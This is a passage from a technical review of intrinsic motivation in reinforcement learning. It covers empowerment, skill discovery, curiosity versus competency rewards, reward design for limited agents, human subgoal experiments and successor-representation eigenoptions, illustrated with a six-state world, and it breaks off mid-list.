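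E[log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)] ≤ I_π(A; S′ | s) ≤ E(s)

and the agent can use log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s) as its reward. The first gap closes when the inverse model is right, and the second when the policy makes full use of the available choices. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (2019) proves that the best inverse model for a given policy is the one that follows from Bayes' rule. In state 3, an agent that picks each move with probability ⅓ and has a perfect inverse model earns 0 + 1.58 = 1.58 bits. If its inverse model is still guessing at random, it earns nothing, although it has just as much control.

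A one-step estimate can also miss control altogether. The tutorial describes a device that shows 0 after the first of two binary actions and reveals after the second whether the two differed. An agent that picks both at random and doesn't remember its first action sees no link between either action and the result, so the estimate is zero at each step. But the two actions together determine the result, so they carry 1 bit of information about it.

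An agent can get stuck even if its estimates are perfect. Suppose the screen in state 1 has a remote control that selects any of the eight pictures. The agent then has ten distinguishable outcomes there, eight pictures and two moves, so state 1 is worth log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits and the agent stays there changing the picture. The tutorial calls this "camping on a toy" and says a better reward probably could not prevent it. It proposes making energy scarce instead. Each action would use some energy, and low energy would make movements noisy, which lowers empowerment. The agent would then have a reason to leave the toy and find food, even without a reward for eating. The tutorial outlines this experiment but has no results yet.

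### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Designers can apply the same idea to whole behaviours by replacing the action with a skill. DIAYN, the algorithm that reproduced differences between individual flies, comes from *Diversity is All You Need* (2018). At the start of each episode it draws a code z at random and gives it to the policy, which keeps it until the episode ends. Training maximises

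F = I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

The first term rewards skills that lead to different states. The second favours varied actions, and the third penalises skills that an observer could identify from the actions alone, without looking at where they lead. Since I(A; Z | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z), the last two terms reduce to one:

F = I(S; Z) + H(A | S, Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

H(Z) is constant because the designer fixes the odds of each code. H(Z | S) falls as it becomes easier to tell from the state which skill is running. The H(A | S, Z) term keeps each skill's actions as random as possible while keeping the skill distinguishable from the others. As with empowerment, a network approximates the unknown probability. This network, the discriminator q(z | s), predicts the skill from the state, and the agent's reward is log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z), plus a bonus for action entropy.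 *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (Lintunen, Ady and colleagues, 2025) notes that the method produced running, hopping and flipping without a task reward.

In the six-state world, the weight that the designer gives the entropy bonus determines where the agent's behaviour divides into skills. Suppose there are three skills, one shuttling between states 1 and 2, one between 3 and 4, and one between 5 and 6. Once they are under way, every state identifies its skill, so I(S; Z) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and the action entropy is zero. Now suppose there are two skills that wander at random, one within each room. I(S; Z) is only 1 bit, but each skill always has two moves to choose from, so at full weight the bonus adds another bit, for a total of 2. The agent therefore prefers these two skills and divides the world at the doorway. At half weight, their total is only 1.5 bits,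 so the agent prefers the three shuttling skills, one of which crosses the doorway.

Skills can also be easy to tell apart but useless. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that starts at the centre of a disc and observes its own position. It can divide the disc into slices, assign one to each skill, and take a small step into the right slice. The discriminator then identifies every skill perfectly, even though the agent stays near its start. Adding more skills only makes the slices thinner. If the discriminator sees several steps at a time, a robot can do something similar by waving its limbs in a different pattern for each skill.

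*Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) traces this to the mutual information itself, which can be the same for two sets of skills even when one explores much better. In the six-state world, a skill that shuttles between states 1 and 2 and another that shuttles between 3 and 4 have 1 bit of mutual information. Replacing the second skill with one that shuttles between 5 and 6 still gives 1 bit, but only this new pair visits the far end of the right room.

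Training makes the problem worse because unfamiliar states bring no reward. With three equally likely skills, the agent earns 1.58 bits in a familiar state that identifies its skill. In a state that no skill has visited, the discriminator has no data, so it should ideally give each skill a probability of ⅓, and the agent earns zero. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) derives this result and concludes that such agents cover the state space poorly. An agent whose skills all stay in the left room would lose reward by visiting the right one.

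### What these skills cover

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) prove in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that skills learned by maximising I(S; Z) do not always include everything an agent might need, however many it learns. They represent each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. The possible shares form a many-sided solid, and every reward that depends only on the state has a best policy at one of the solid's corners. Skills that maximise I(S; Z) also lie at corners, so each is the best policy for some reward. But the number of distinct skills is limited, and any beyond that limit are duplicates, even if some corners still have no skill.

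The three shuttling skills illustrate the gap. No set of skills in the six-state world can score above their 1.58 bits in the long run, so adding a fourth does not raise the score. Suppose a task then gives a reward of 1 in states 1 and 3 and nothing elsewhere. The best policy shuttles between those two states and gets a reward of 1 per step, while the best of the three existing skills gets half that. In this small world, some larger sets with the same score do include the missing skill, but learning them would not raise the agent's score.

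Eysenbach and colleagues also found a sense in which these skills are the best possible preparation. Suppose an agent starts from a distribution of states ρ, an adversary chooses a reward r, and the agent adapts to a new distribution ρ*. Its cost is the reward it still misses, called regret, plus the distance it had to move. They prove that

min_ρ max_r min_{ρ*} [regret(ρ*, r) + D(ρ* ‖ ρ)] = max I(S; Z)

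and that the best starting point ρ is the average of the learned skills. For the three shuttles, this means equal time in all six states, a sensible default for an agent that could face any task. The theorem assumes an idealised form of adaptation, because it charges nothing for collecting data and ignores errors in learning.

Newer methods mostly address this by giving the agent a reason to travel. *Explore, Discover and Learn* separates exploration from the discovery of skills, so that the skills can cover states the agent has already found. The 2024 paper on successor state measures replaces the mutual information with a variant that explored better than both earlier skill methods and methods designed purely for exploration. CIC combines the skill reward with a reward for unfamiliar transitions. CSF gives each skill a direction in a learned representation and rewards the agent for moving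 that way. These changes help to prevent skills that each cover only a tiny slice of states, but most of them add curiosity or coverage back alongside control.

"Control" is ambiguous, and an agent could do well by one measure of it and badly by another. Lintunen and colleagues match formal rewards to four meanings of competence in psychology: having an effect, using a skill, performing a task well, and becoming more capable. A method called RIDE rewards effects with ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖/√N(s′), the size of the change in the agent's learned features divided by the square root of the number of visits to the new state. DIAYN rewards the use of a recognisable skill. Variational Intrinsic Control, an earlier method, also learns which skills suit the current starting state, whereas DIAYN picks them at random.

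### Hierarchy and goals without reward

DIAYN doesn't specify how an agent should combine its skills or what it should use them for. In *Reward is not Necessary*, Ringstrom (2022) tries to answer both questions with empowerment. The agent in this paper has internal bodily states and can become permanently stuck in a fatal one. It chooses plans by how much they increase its empowerment, and Ringstrom calls this increase valence. Death would leave the agent unable to affect anything, so it has a reason to stay alive even without a reward for survival.

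Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, develop the method further. For each goal g, they calculate the probability of reaching it from state x without breaking a constraint:

κ_g(x) = max_a [f₁(x, a) + f₂(x, a) Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ_g(x′)]

f₁ is the probability that the agent achieves the goal safely at this step, and f₂ is the probability that it has neither achieved the goal nor broken a constraint and can continue. Companion equations produce an option for the goal and a record of where and when that option is likely to end. The agent can chain these records to plan from goal to goal, and it can measure its empowerment over options as well as single actions.

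Their example is a key that opens a door. With single actions and a horizon of three steps, the key increases empowerment only near the door. With options, it increases empowerment across the whole map. The same happens in the six-state world if a locked door blocks the doorway. With single actions, having the key adds log₂ 3 − 1 = 0.58 bits of empowerment in state 3 and nothing in states 1 and 2. With one option for reaching each of the six states, the agent has three possible destinations without the key and six with it, so the key adds log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit anywhere in the left room. The agent therefore has a reason to fetch the key before it can see the door.

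This helps explain goal formation, because an object becomes worth having for what it makes possible. But once the door is open, the agent can reach the same six destinations from every state, so no plan increases its empowerment further. The agent still has no reason to collect the prize unless the prize makes something else possible.

The designer also has to supply the hierarchy's separate state spaces (location, thirst, possession of the key), the rules that connect them and the goals for which the agent builds options. Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that searching through sequences of options can take exponential time, and they doubt that current networks trained on reward would discover this structure. Their work shows how an agent can use empowerment to choose among goals when much of the structure is already provided.

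*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* proposes to learn more of this structure by stacking time scales. DIAYN could provide skills as low-level actions, and empowerment over several skills could train a slower policy to choose among them. This policy would need a compressed description of the situation. In a strategy game, for instance, which side holds the territory when an attack ends matters more than the pixels on the screen. In a related two-level design, the lower level first explores using a mix of learning progress, prediction error and diversity. The upper level then sets a target g in the learned representation, and the lower level earns d(z_t, g) − d(z_{t+1}, g), the reduction in its distance from the target. The paper presents both designs as research proposals. The two-level design relies on curiosity from the start, so its success would not show that control alone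 is enough.

### Control and curiosity compared

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tests 24 intrinsic rewards in a single framework based on DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains policies on sequences the model generates. Nine rewards measure curiosity, four measure entropy (how widely the agent spreads its visits) and eleven measure competency, including empowerment and DIAYN. The study combines each reward with three ways of learning representations: reconstructing the current observation, predicting the next observation in latent space, and matching the latent state to an encoding of the current observation. The intrinsic reward can affect the world model only through the experience it leads the agent to collect.

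Curiosity rewards did best overall. Keller and colleagues ranked all the rewards in six settings on a scale from 0 to 100, then averaged the four best from each family, using the representation that suited the family best. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53. They chose the best four after seeing the results, which should have helped competency most because it had eleven candidates, but it still scored lowest. No single reward was best in every setting. On 25 simulated control tasks in which the agent sensed its own body, several curiosity rewards did about equally well. When agents played the survival game Craftax without first training on its score, plain prediction error did especially well.

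The best agent after practice in Craftax had been trained with Never Give Up, a reward that multiplies novelty within an episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime. It scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, against 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The second agent needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up, but this comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of exploration that the first had already taken. Never Give Up also draws on the study of control, because it measures novelty within an episode using features from an inverse model, which favour what the agent's actions affect.

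The competency rewards performed worst when agents saw images. Many of them beat random exploration on the body-sensing tasks, but many did no better than it in Craftax. They also fell far behind on a walking task when a camera replaced the body sensors, so the problem wasn't limited to Craftax. Keller and colleagues suspect that the cause is the estimates of mutual information, which are hard to learn from complex observations. This would matter because, under the inverse-model bound, a poor guess about the action or skill lowers the reward even when the agent's control is unchanged. In Craftax, competency rewards did better with the two representations that don't reconstruct images. This fits the explanation, since a reconstruction has to preserve details that the agent can't affect.

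The comparison is less decisive about control as a principle. Its empowerment rewards measure control only one step ahead, and some are computed without searching for the best distribution over actions. The world model doesn't receive the skill codes, and the policies for later tasks don't reuse the skills. The experiments therefore measure how useful each reward is for collecting data, but they don't test whether an agent can reuse its skills, which is the main promise of learning them.

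In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) study how rewarding control affects exploration. Their agents start in the corner of a grid with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice, and must pass through a narrow gap to reach the rest of the grid. In the simpler experiment, the agent counts transitions in a table and calculates one-step empowerment with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often slid into the lava while trying to learn about the ice. An agent rewarded for empowerment never died, but it also didn't leave its starting state.

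One likely reason is that the table begins with equal probabilities for every outcome. Where the agent has never acted, all its actions appear to have the same effect, so its estimated empowerment there is zero. It has to explore to discover that it has control, but empowerment doesn't reward exploration. Adding information gain to empowerment solved much of the problem. The combined agent explored most of the grid, avoided places it recognised as uncontrollable, and discovered more states per death.

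A second experiment used DreamerV3 agents that learned their representations from pixels. The empowerment agent explored its corner room but still failed to get through the gap. In other environments, agents trained on novelty or information gain did better at later tasks when the world was deterministic, and agents trained on empowerment did better when it was random. In random worlds, the estimate of information gain was often high for noise that couldn't be learned, and the agent watched walls that moved at random. Combinations of empowerment and information gain generally matched or beat either reward alone, though the advantage was smaller than with the table. Mantiuk and colleagues suggest that future agents could adjust the balance between the two to suit the environment. This would require another rule for setting the weights.

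## Limited time and computation as the common cause

An agent that mixes curiosity with control needs a rule for how much of each to use, and the agent's own limits might provide one. Single actions are always enough to express an optimal policy, so an agent with unlimited data and computation would gain nothing from options. It wouldn't need a curiosity bonus either, because it could work out the value of every plan, including plans to find something out. In the six-state world, it would read the sign exactly when doing so raised its expected reward. It would guess if a wrong guess added only one step and go to the sign if a wrong guess ended the trial, even though it gets no reward for information itself.

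Real agents have limited time and computation. Suppose an agent in state 1 knows that the prize is in state 6 but can plan only two steps ahead. The prize is three steps away, so every move looks equally good, and the agent wanders between states 1 and 2 until it happens to enter state 3. On average it takes four steps to reach the prize instead of three. A small reward for entering unvisited states reduces the average to 3.5, because the agent no longer turns back from state 2 to state 1. A subgoal at state 4 reduces it to three, because state 4 is within two steps of state 1 and the prize is one step from state 4. Curiosity and decomposition can therefore make up for the same limit, and an agent that plans three steps ahead needs neither. The agent can use the curiosity reward without a map, but something has to supply the subgoal.

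### The best reward for a limited agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a method for choosing rewards. They separate two scores that designers usually treat as one. Fitness is the outer score, such as the amount of food an agent eats in its lifetime. Reward is the signal the agent learns from. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest fitness:

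r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)]

Here R is a set of candidate rewards, M is an environment drawn from a distribution P, h is the whole life of agent A as it learns from reward r in that environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. Because R includes fitness itself, the best reward in R can never do worse than fitness, and it can do better if the agent is too limited to maximise fitness directly.

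In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, an agent lives on a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating adds to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best purely food-based reward also penalised thirst. A penalty of about 0.04 worked best, and some rewards that kept the agent free of thirst for longer left it too little time to eat.

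A later experiment produced something closer to curiosity. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, put an agent on a 3 by 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. There is a worm at the end of one corridor, and when the agent eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The agent can't see a worm until it gets there, and its model keeps no record of which corridors it has just checked. The candidate rewards had the form

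r = β_F φ_F + β_c (1 − 1/c)

where φ_F is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. The second term rewards the agent for doing what it hasn't done recently.

Over 10,000 steps, an agent rewarded only for eating ate 1.09 worms on average, compared with 60.5 for an agent that moved at random and 408.7 for the agent with the best reward. The agent rewarded only for eating did badly because its model predicted food where it had found some before, the one place where the next worm never appears. The best reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and the recency term a weight of 0.989. A bonus that never fades kept an agent in the six-state world from collecting its prize, but the worm-eating agent needs such a bonus because the worm keeps moving.

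The same paper describes an agent that has to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised hunger less while a box was half-open, so the agent practised opening boxes for 10,000 steps before any of them contained food. Opening boxes was a goal in the sense that the agent's reward favoured it, although fitness depended only on food. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in degree, according to how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to fitness.

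If the bonus helps because the agent is limited, it should stop helping when the limits are removed. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by letting the agent see the worm and varying how many steps ahead it could plan. With no planning, the agent moved at random whatever its reward. With eight steps or more, it could plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and the recency bonus did not help. At depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, and at some depths it helped as much as planning at least two more steps ahead.

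Sorg and colleagues also tested an agent with a better memory, which kept track of the corridors it had checked. When the worm was hidden again, this agent ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps with no bonus, while the forgetful agent with the best bonus ate about 75. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unlimited agents never need a reward that differs from the designer's, and these two experiments are good evidence for it in small worlds.

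The framework determines how strong a bonus should be but gives less guidance on what kind to use. The researchers included the recency term because they expected systematic exploration to help, and the search only had to find its weight. Trying every candidate also takes a lot of computation, since each one needs many simulated lifetimes, and *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* points out that this doesn't scale. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced the exhaustive search with a method that adjusts the reward gradually during the agent's lifetime. This takes less computation, but someone still has to supply the outer score.

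### Three reasons to divide at the doorway

The six states form 15 pairs. In nine of them, the two states are in different rooms, so every route between them goes through the doorway. If we count the ends of each route, states 3 and 4 each lie on the shortest route for 11 of the 15 pairs, while each of the other states lies only on the five routes that start or end there. A state's betweenness centrality is the share of shortest routes that include it. A high score makes a state a natural candidate for a subgoal, but it doesn't explain why an agent should want subgoals. Psychologists have proposed three explanations, all starting from the limits of the person or agent doing the planning.

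**Compression.** *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) proposes that the best hierarchy is the one that describes the solutions to all of an agent's tasks in the fewest bits. An option saves bits when many solutions can reuse it. In the six-state world, the trip from 1 to 5 takes 1 + 1.58 + 1.58 = 4.17 bits as single moves, because the agent has two choices in state 1 and three in each of states 3 and 4. If the agent also has an option for leaving each room, it chooses only twice, among three choices in state 1 and four in state 4, which takes 1.58 + 2 = 3.58 bits. But the trip from 1 to 2 now takes 1.58 bits instead of 1, because the option adds a third choice in state 1.

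Dividing the world at the doorway takes about 83 bits over all 30 trips (each pair in both directions), including the bits that define the options, compared with 74 for leaving it whole. Compression alone would therefore not divide a world this small, but it does favour a division at the bottleneck in the larger layouts that Solway and colleagues studied. They prove that the best hierarchy by this measure also minimises the geometric mean number of trial-and-error attempts needed to find a solution. In their simulation of four connected rooms, an agent with ready-made routines for reaching the doorways learned much faster than one without a hierarchy. An agent with routines for reaching the corners learned much more slowly than either.

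**Inferring structure.** *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (Tomov, Yagati and colleagues, 2020) treats decomposition as a guess about how the world is organised. In its model, states belong to hidden clusters, with many connections inside each cluster and few between them, and the clusters are inferred by Bayes' rule. Good clusters greatly reduce the computation needed for planning. With N states and L levels of clusters, the effort to start a plan grows roughly as N^(1/L) + L. For a billion states and nine levels, this is 10 + 9 = 19 units, against a billion for a search through individual states. However, the planner ignores most connections between clusters and may miss a shortcut.

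This model also predicts that people will group places that occur in the same tasks, even when the map has no natural clusters. Tomov and colleagues trained 87 people on such a map, a network of ten subway stations, using trips that should have led them to group certain stations. On a test trip with two equally long routes, 58 people set off on the one that crossed fewer boundaries between the expected groups. In a second experiment that route was the longer one, and 53 of 78 people still chose it. Different rewards at different stations could also create groups, which is hard to explain by planning effort alone.

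**Planning cost.** Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, put the effort of planning directly into the objective. If ℓ is the length of the plan that a search finds from state s to subgoal z, and t is the time the search takes, the value of that stretch is

R(s, z) = −E[ℓ + t | s, z]

To reach a final goal g, the planner picks the best sequence from a set of subgoals Z:

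V_Z(s, g) = max_{z ∈ Z ∪ {g}} [R(s, z) + V_Z(z, g)], with V_Z(g, g) = 0

The value of the whole set is the average over the tasks that the agent may face:

V(Z) = Σ p(s, g) V_Z(s, g)

The best subgoals therefore depend on the map, the tasks and the search method.

Iterative deepening, for example, is a search that checks every route of one step, then starts again with routes of up to two steps, and so on. On the trip from 1 to 5, it checks 15.5 states on average, counting repeats. With state 4 as a subgoal, it plans two shorter trips and checks 10.5. Averaged over all 30 trips, a subgoal on either side of the doorway reduces the count from 7.7 to 6.2, while a subgoal at 1, 2, 5 or 6 doesn't reduce it. The route is the same length with or without the subgoal, so the whole gain comes from easier planning.

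Other search methods lead to different answers. Breadth-first search visits states in order of their distance from the start and never looks at the same one twice. With state 4 as a subgoal, it needs 7 looks instead of 5.5 for the trip from 1 to 5, because it has to start a second search. The subgoal neither helps nor hurts an agent that wanders at random, since the agent has to pass through the doorway anyway. Subgoals can also fail to help breadth-first search in larger worlds. In *Resource-rational Task Decomposition to Minimize Planning Costs*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2020) found that no subgoal helped it in a ten-state world with two clusters and an obvious bottleneck, although one subgoal cut its search on an open grid from 49 states to 26.

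### How people divide a map

People do seem to notice bottlenecks. In the first of four experiments by Solway and colleagues, 40 people learned which of ten locations in a town were next to each other, without seeing a map. They then chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. After an adjustment for chance, their first choice was one of the two bottleneck locations 4.4 times as often as it was one of the others. The town had the same layout as the ten-state world in which breadth-first search gains nothing from a subgoal, so either people plan in some other way or they choose bus stops for other reasons.

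The three explanations usually favour the same places on maps with obvious bottlenecks, so such maps can't be used to tell them apart. Correa and colleagues therefore started from all 11,117 ways of connecting eight places, sampled 30 maps from those with enough suitably long trips, and gave each participant one map. The places appeared in a random order around a circle, and participants saw only the connections from their current place as they travelled. Each person made 30 longer trips and 30 one-step trips, which the researchers chose to even out how often people visited each place. Of the 952 people who finished, 806 found short enough routes to be included in the analysis.

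The participants then answered three kinds of question. For ten trips, they chose a place they would visit along the way, and later named a subgoal for the same trips. Finally, they chose one place they would like to be able to teleport to. The table uses a likelihood-ratio statistic to show how much better each explanation predicts these answers than random choice does, with higher values meaning better predictions.

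| Explanation | Named subgoal | Place along the way | Teleport destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness centrality | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
| Planning cost, breadth-first search | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Compression | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Structure inference | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

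Planning cost with iterative deepening did better than compression and structure inference on every question. Correa and colleagues had registered the comparison with compression in advance, so they didn't choose this search method after seeing that it fit. Betweenness centrality did even better. Its predictions are close to those of iterative deepening, so people may use something like centrality as a shortcut. But centrality can't be the full explanation, because calculating it requires the shortest routes between all pairs of places, which the participants are unlikely to have worked out.

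The experiment also relies on what people said about their subgoals. During the trips, the instructions suggested that subgoals might help. When several routes were equally short, the route people had taken passed through the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had chosen among those routes at random. The link is real but weak, perhaps partly because minutes passed between the trips and the naming of subgoals. Compression and structure inference may also have been at a disadvantage, since both divide a map into regions and the researchers had to decide how to turn those regions into subgoals.

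### What hierarchy gains and costs in machines

Klissarov and colleagues describe several benefits for artificial agents besides better exploration. An agent that learns from a sequence of large decisions can more easily tell which ones led to success, because there are fewer to consider. It can reuse its skills in new tasks. It can also plan further ahead with an imperfect world model, because modelling whole behaviours takes fewer predictions and gives errors less chance to build up.

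These benefits have to outweigh the computation needed to find the hierarchy. In the six-state world, a subgoal at the doorway saves iterative deepening an average of 1.5 looks per trip. If the agent has to plan all 30 trips once to discover that the doorway is useful, it uses 230 looks and needs about 153 further trips to save that many. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that hierarchy is most worthwhile for agents that face many related tasks or can take their skills from existing data or a pretrained model. Even after the hierarchy is found, an agent that commits to a skill for many steps makes fewer decisions but reacts more slowly when something changes.

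It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the hierarchy itself. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested its supposed benefits separately on walking, navigation and object-handling tasks, and found that most of the improvement came from better exploration. Easier policy learning and the layered structure itself contributed much less. Agents without a hierarchy did about as well when they used simpler exploration methods that borrowed ideas from hierarchy.

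This supports the idea that curiosity and decomposition often address the same problem. It also suggests that an agent may need the benefits of a hierarchy only while it learns. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (2025) applies this idea by training a single policy with the help of policies for reaching subgoals, so that the finished agent can act without a separate layer to choose subgoals. But Nachum and colleagues studied individual tasks, and Klissarov and colleagues expect hierarchy to be worthwhile when it is reused across many tasks.

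### Whether reward is enough

In 2021, *Reward is Enough*, by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, made the much broader claim that maximising reward could account for intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. A squirrel that maximises the food it gets has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and plan for the winter. Similarly, an agent that keeps finding ways to increase its reward in a rich enough environment should eventually acquire whatever abilities that environment demands. If this claim is right, researchers don't need a separate principle for curiosity or decomposition.

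Critics usually reply that this claim describes a pressure but not a mechanism. Natural selection explains why animals have eyes, but not how a lens focuses light. In the worm experiment, for example, the agent rewarded only for eating had exactly the right reward, yet it ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. A defender of the claim can answer that this agent was too weak, since one with a better memory did very well on the same reward, and that the outer search for a reward judged candidates only by food eaten and still settled on a strong exploration bonus. So reward was enough for the search but not for the limited agent, and the search succeeded only because the researchers had included a useful bonus among the candidates.

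The claim is also hard to refute. If an ability fails to appear, the claim's defenders can say that the environment didn't require it or that the agent wasn't powerful enough. An agent that never reads the sign is behaving perfectly well if wrong guesses carry little penalty. The claim becomes testable only when someone specifies the environment and the agent's limits beforehand, and those limits then provide much of the explanation. They explain how an agent pursues an end, but the end itself still comes from the outer score.

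The case for limits as a common cause of exploration and subgoal formation would be stronger if both depended on the same limit. Researchers could test this by gradually increasing how far ahead agents capable of both can plan, and seeing whether the two behaviors fade together. Existing experiments each cover only one of the two. The agents that Sorg and colleagues studied had no options, and the planners in Correa's model had a complete map, so they had nothing to explore.

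## One map of future states that yields both exploration and subgoals

Exploration and decomposition would be more closely connected if an agent took both from a single internal map. The best-developed candidate for such a map is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For each state, it gives the number of times the agent can expect to be in every state from then on, with later visits counting for less:

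M(s, j) = E_π[Σ_t γ^t 1{S_t = j} | S_0 = s]

Here 1{S_t = j} is 1 if the agent is in state j at time t and 0 otherwise. Let P be the table of probabilities that an agent following policy π moves from one state to another in one step. P² then covers two steps, P³ three steps, and so on, so

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

where the identity matrix I counts the state the agent is in now. Suppose an agent in the six-state world walks at random, choosing each neighbouring state with equal probability. With γ = 0.9, four of the six rows of M are as follows.

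| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 | to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 1.91 | 2.46 | 1.45 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 3.01 | 1.77 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.77 | 3.01 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.45 | 2.46 | 1.91 | 2.60 |

Every row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The table also makes it easy to evaluate a policy, because v = Mr, where r lists the reward for being in each state. If state 6 gave a reward of 1 on every visit, the last column would give the value of each starting state. If the reward moved to state 5, the agent could read the values from column 5 without learning anything new about the world.

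The agent doesn't need to know P to learn M. It can start with zeros and, after each step from s to s′, update the row for s:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η[1{s = j} + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

This is temporal-difference learning, which corrects an earlier prediction with a later one. With a step size η of 0.1, the first move from 3 to 4 raises M(3, 3) to 0.1. The agent's first move out of 4 likewise raises M(4, 4) to 0.1. The next move from 3 to 4 then raises M(3, 4) to 0.009, so the row for state 3 begins to include states beyond the doorway.

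### Patterns that last

If every state has a number, multiplying by P replaces each number with the average of the numbers one random step ahead. This changes the shape of most patterns, but an eigenvector of P is only multiplied by a factor λ, its eigenvalue. The pattern with 1 in state 1, −1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere has λ = −0.5, so it halves in size at every step, because the agent soon moves between the two states. A pattern that contrasts the two rooms has λ = 0.795 and fades much more slowly, because the agent changes rooms less often.

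M has the same eigenvectors as P but multiplies each by 1 + γλ + γ²λ² + … = 1/(1 − γλ). This is 3.52 for the contrast between the rooms and 0.69 for the contrast between states 1 and 2. The leading eigenvectors of M therefore describe large-scale differences, which persist as the agent moves around. The first eigenvector gives every state the same number, so it doesn't distinguish them. The second is about (0.46, 0.46, 0.27, −0.27, −0.46, −0.46), which separates the rooms and places the doorway states in between.

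Researchers had already found such patterns with the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes which states are connected. In *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017) prove that the two methods produce the same eigenvectors, except that each state's number is rescaled. The proof assumes that the agent follows a random walk and can reverse its moves.

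### Options from eigenvectors

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, turned each eigenvector e into an intrinsic reward:

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

The resulting behaviour is called an eigenoption. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so each one gives two options that lead in opposite directions. With the sign that rewards moving towards the right room, the agent in the six-state world earns about 0.19 for stepping from 1 or 2 to 3, 0.55 for crossing the doorway, and another 0.19 for going on to 5 or 6. Moving between 5 and 6 earns nothing, and returning to 4 earns −0.19. An eigenoption ends where no action leads to any further gain, so this one can start in states 1 to 4 and stops in 5 or 6.

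The agent gets its largest single reward at the doorway but doesn't stop there. By contrast, one-step empowerment favours states 3 and 4, and theories based on bottlenecks or the computation needed for planning put a subgoal on one side of the doorway. Machado and colleagues found the same disagreement in a grid with four connected rooms, where the fifth eigenoption was the first to end at the entrance to a doorway. In the six-state world, the first such option comes from the third eigenvector, about (−0.36, −0.36, 0.49, 0.49, −0.36, −0.36), and leads to the nearer side of the doorway.

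Other methods take different subgoals from similar maps. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes one that divides the states by the signs of an eigenvector, which puts the boundary between states 3 and 4. Another groups states with similar rows of M and uses the centre of each group as a subgoal. It finds bottlenecks much more often than eigenoptions do. The method in *Option Discovery in the Absence of Rewards with Manifold Analysis* (2020) favours states that a random walk seldom visits, which the paper says often include bottlenecks. In the six-state world the bottlenecks are not among them, because a random walk spends 3/14 of its time in each doorway state and 2/14 in each of the others. The subgoals therefore depend on both the map and the designer's rule for reading it.

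Ending at the far side makes sense for exploration. A random walk in the six-state world takes 9.8 steps on average to get from one state to another. If the agent can also choose the two options from the second eigenvector, with all available choices equally likely, the average falls to 5.8. Options for going to states 3 and 4 reduce it only to 8.2, because they keep bringing the agent back to the middle.

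In the larger four-room grid, Machado and colleagues found that options leading only to doorways made random exploration worse than having no options. Using only the first few eigenoptions also made it worse, since an agent close to an unexplored corner might pick an option that carried it away. Exploration improved only when the agent had enough options of different lengths. Agents learning a route to a goal did best with 64 options.

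### The option-discovery cycle

An agent in a new world has no map to start from, and random movement may not show it enough of the world to make a good one. In their 2021 paper, Machado and colleagues describe a cycle in which each option helps the agent to improve the map:

1. **Explore.** The agent moves at random and records its transitions.
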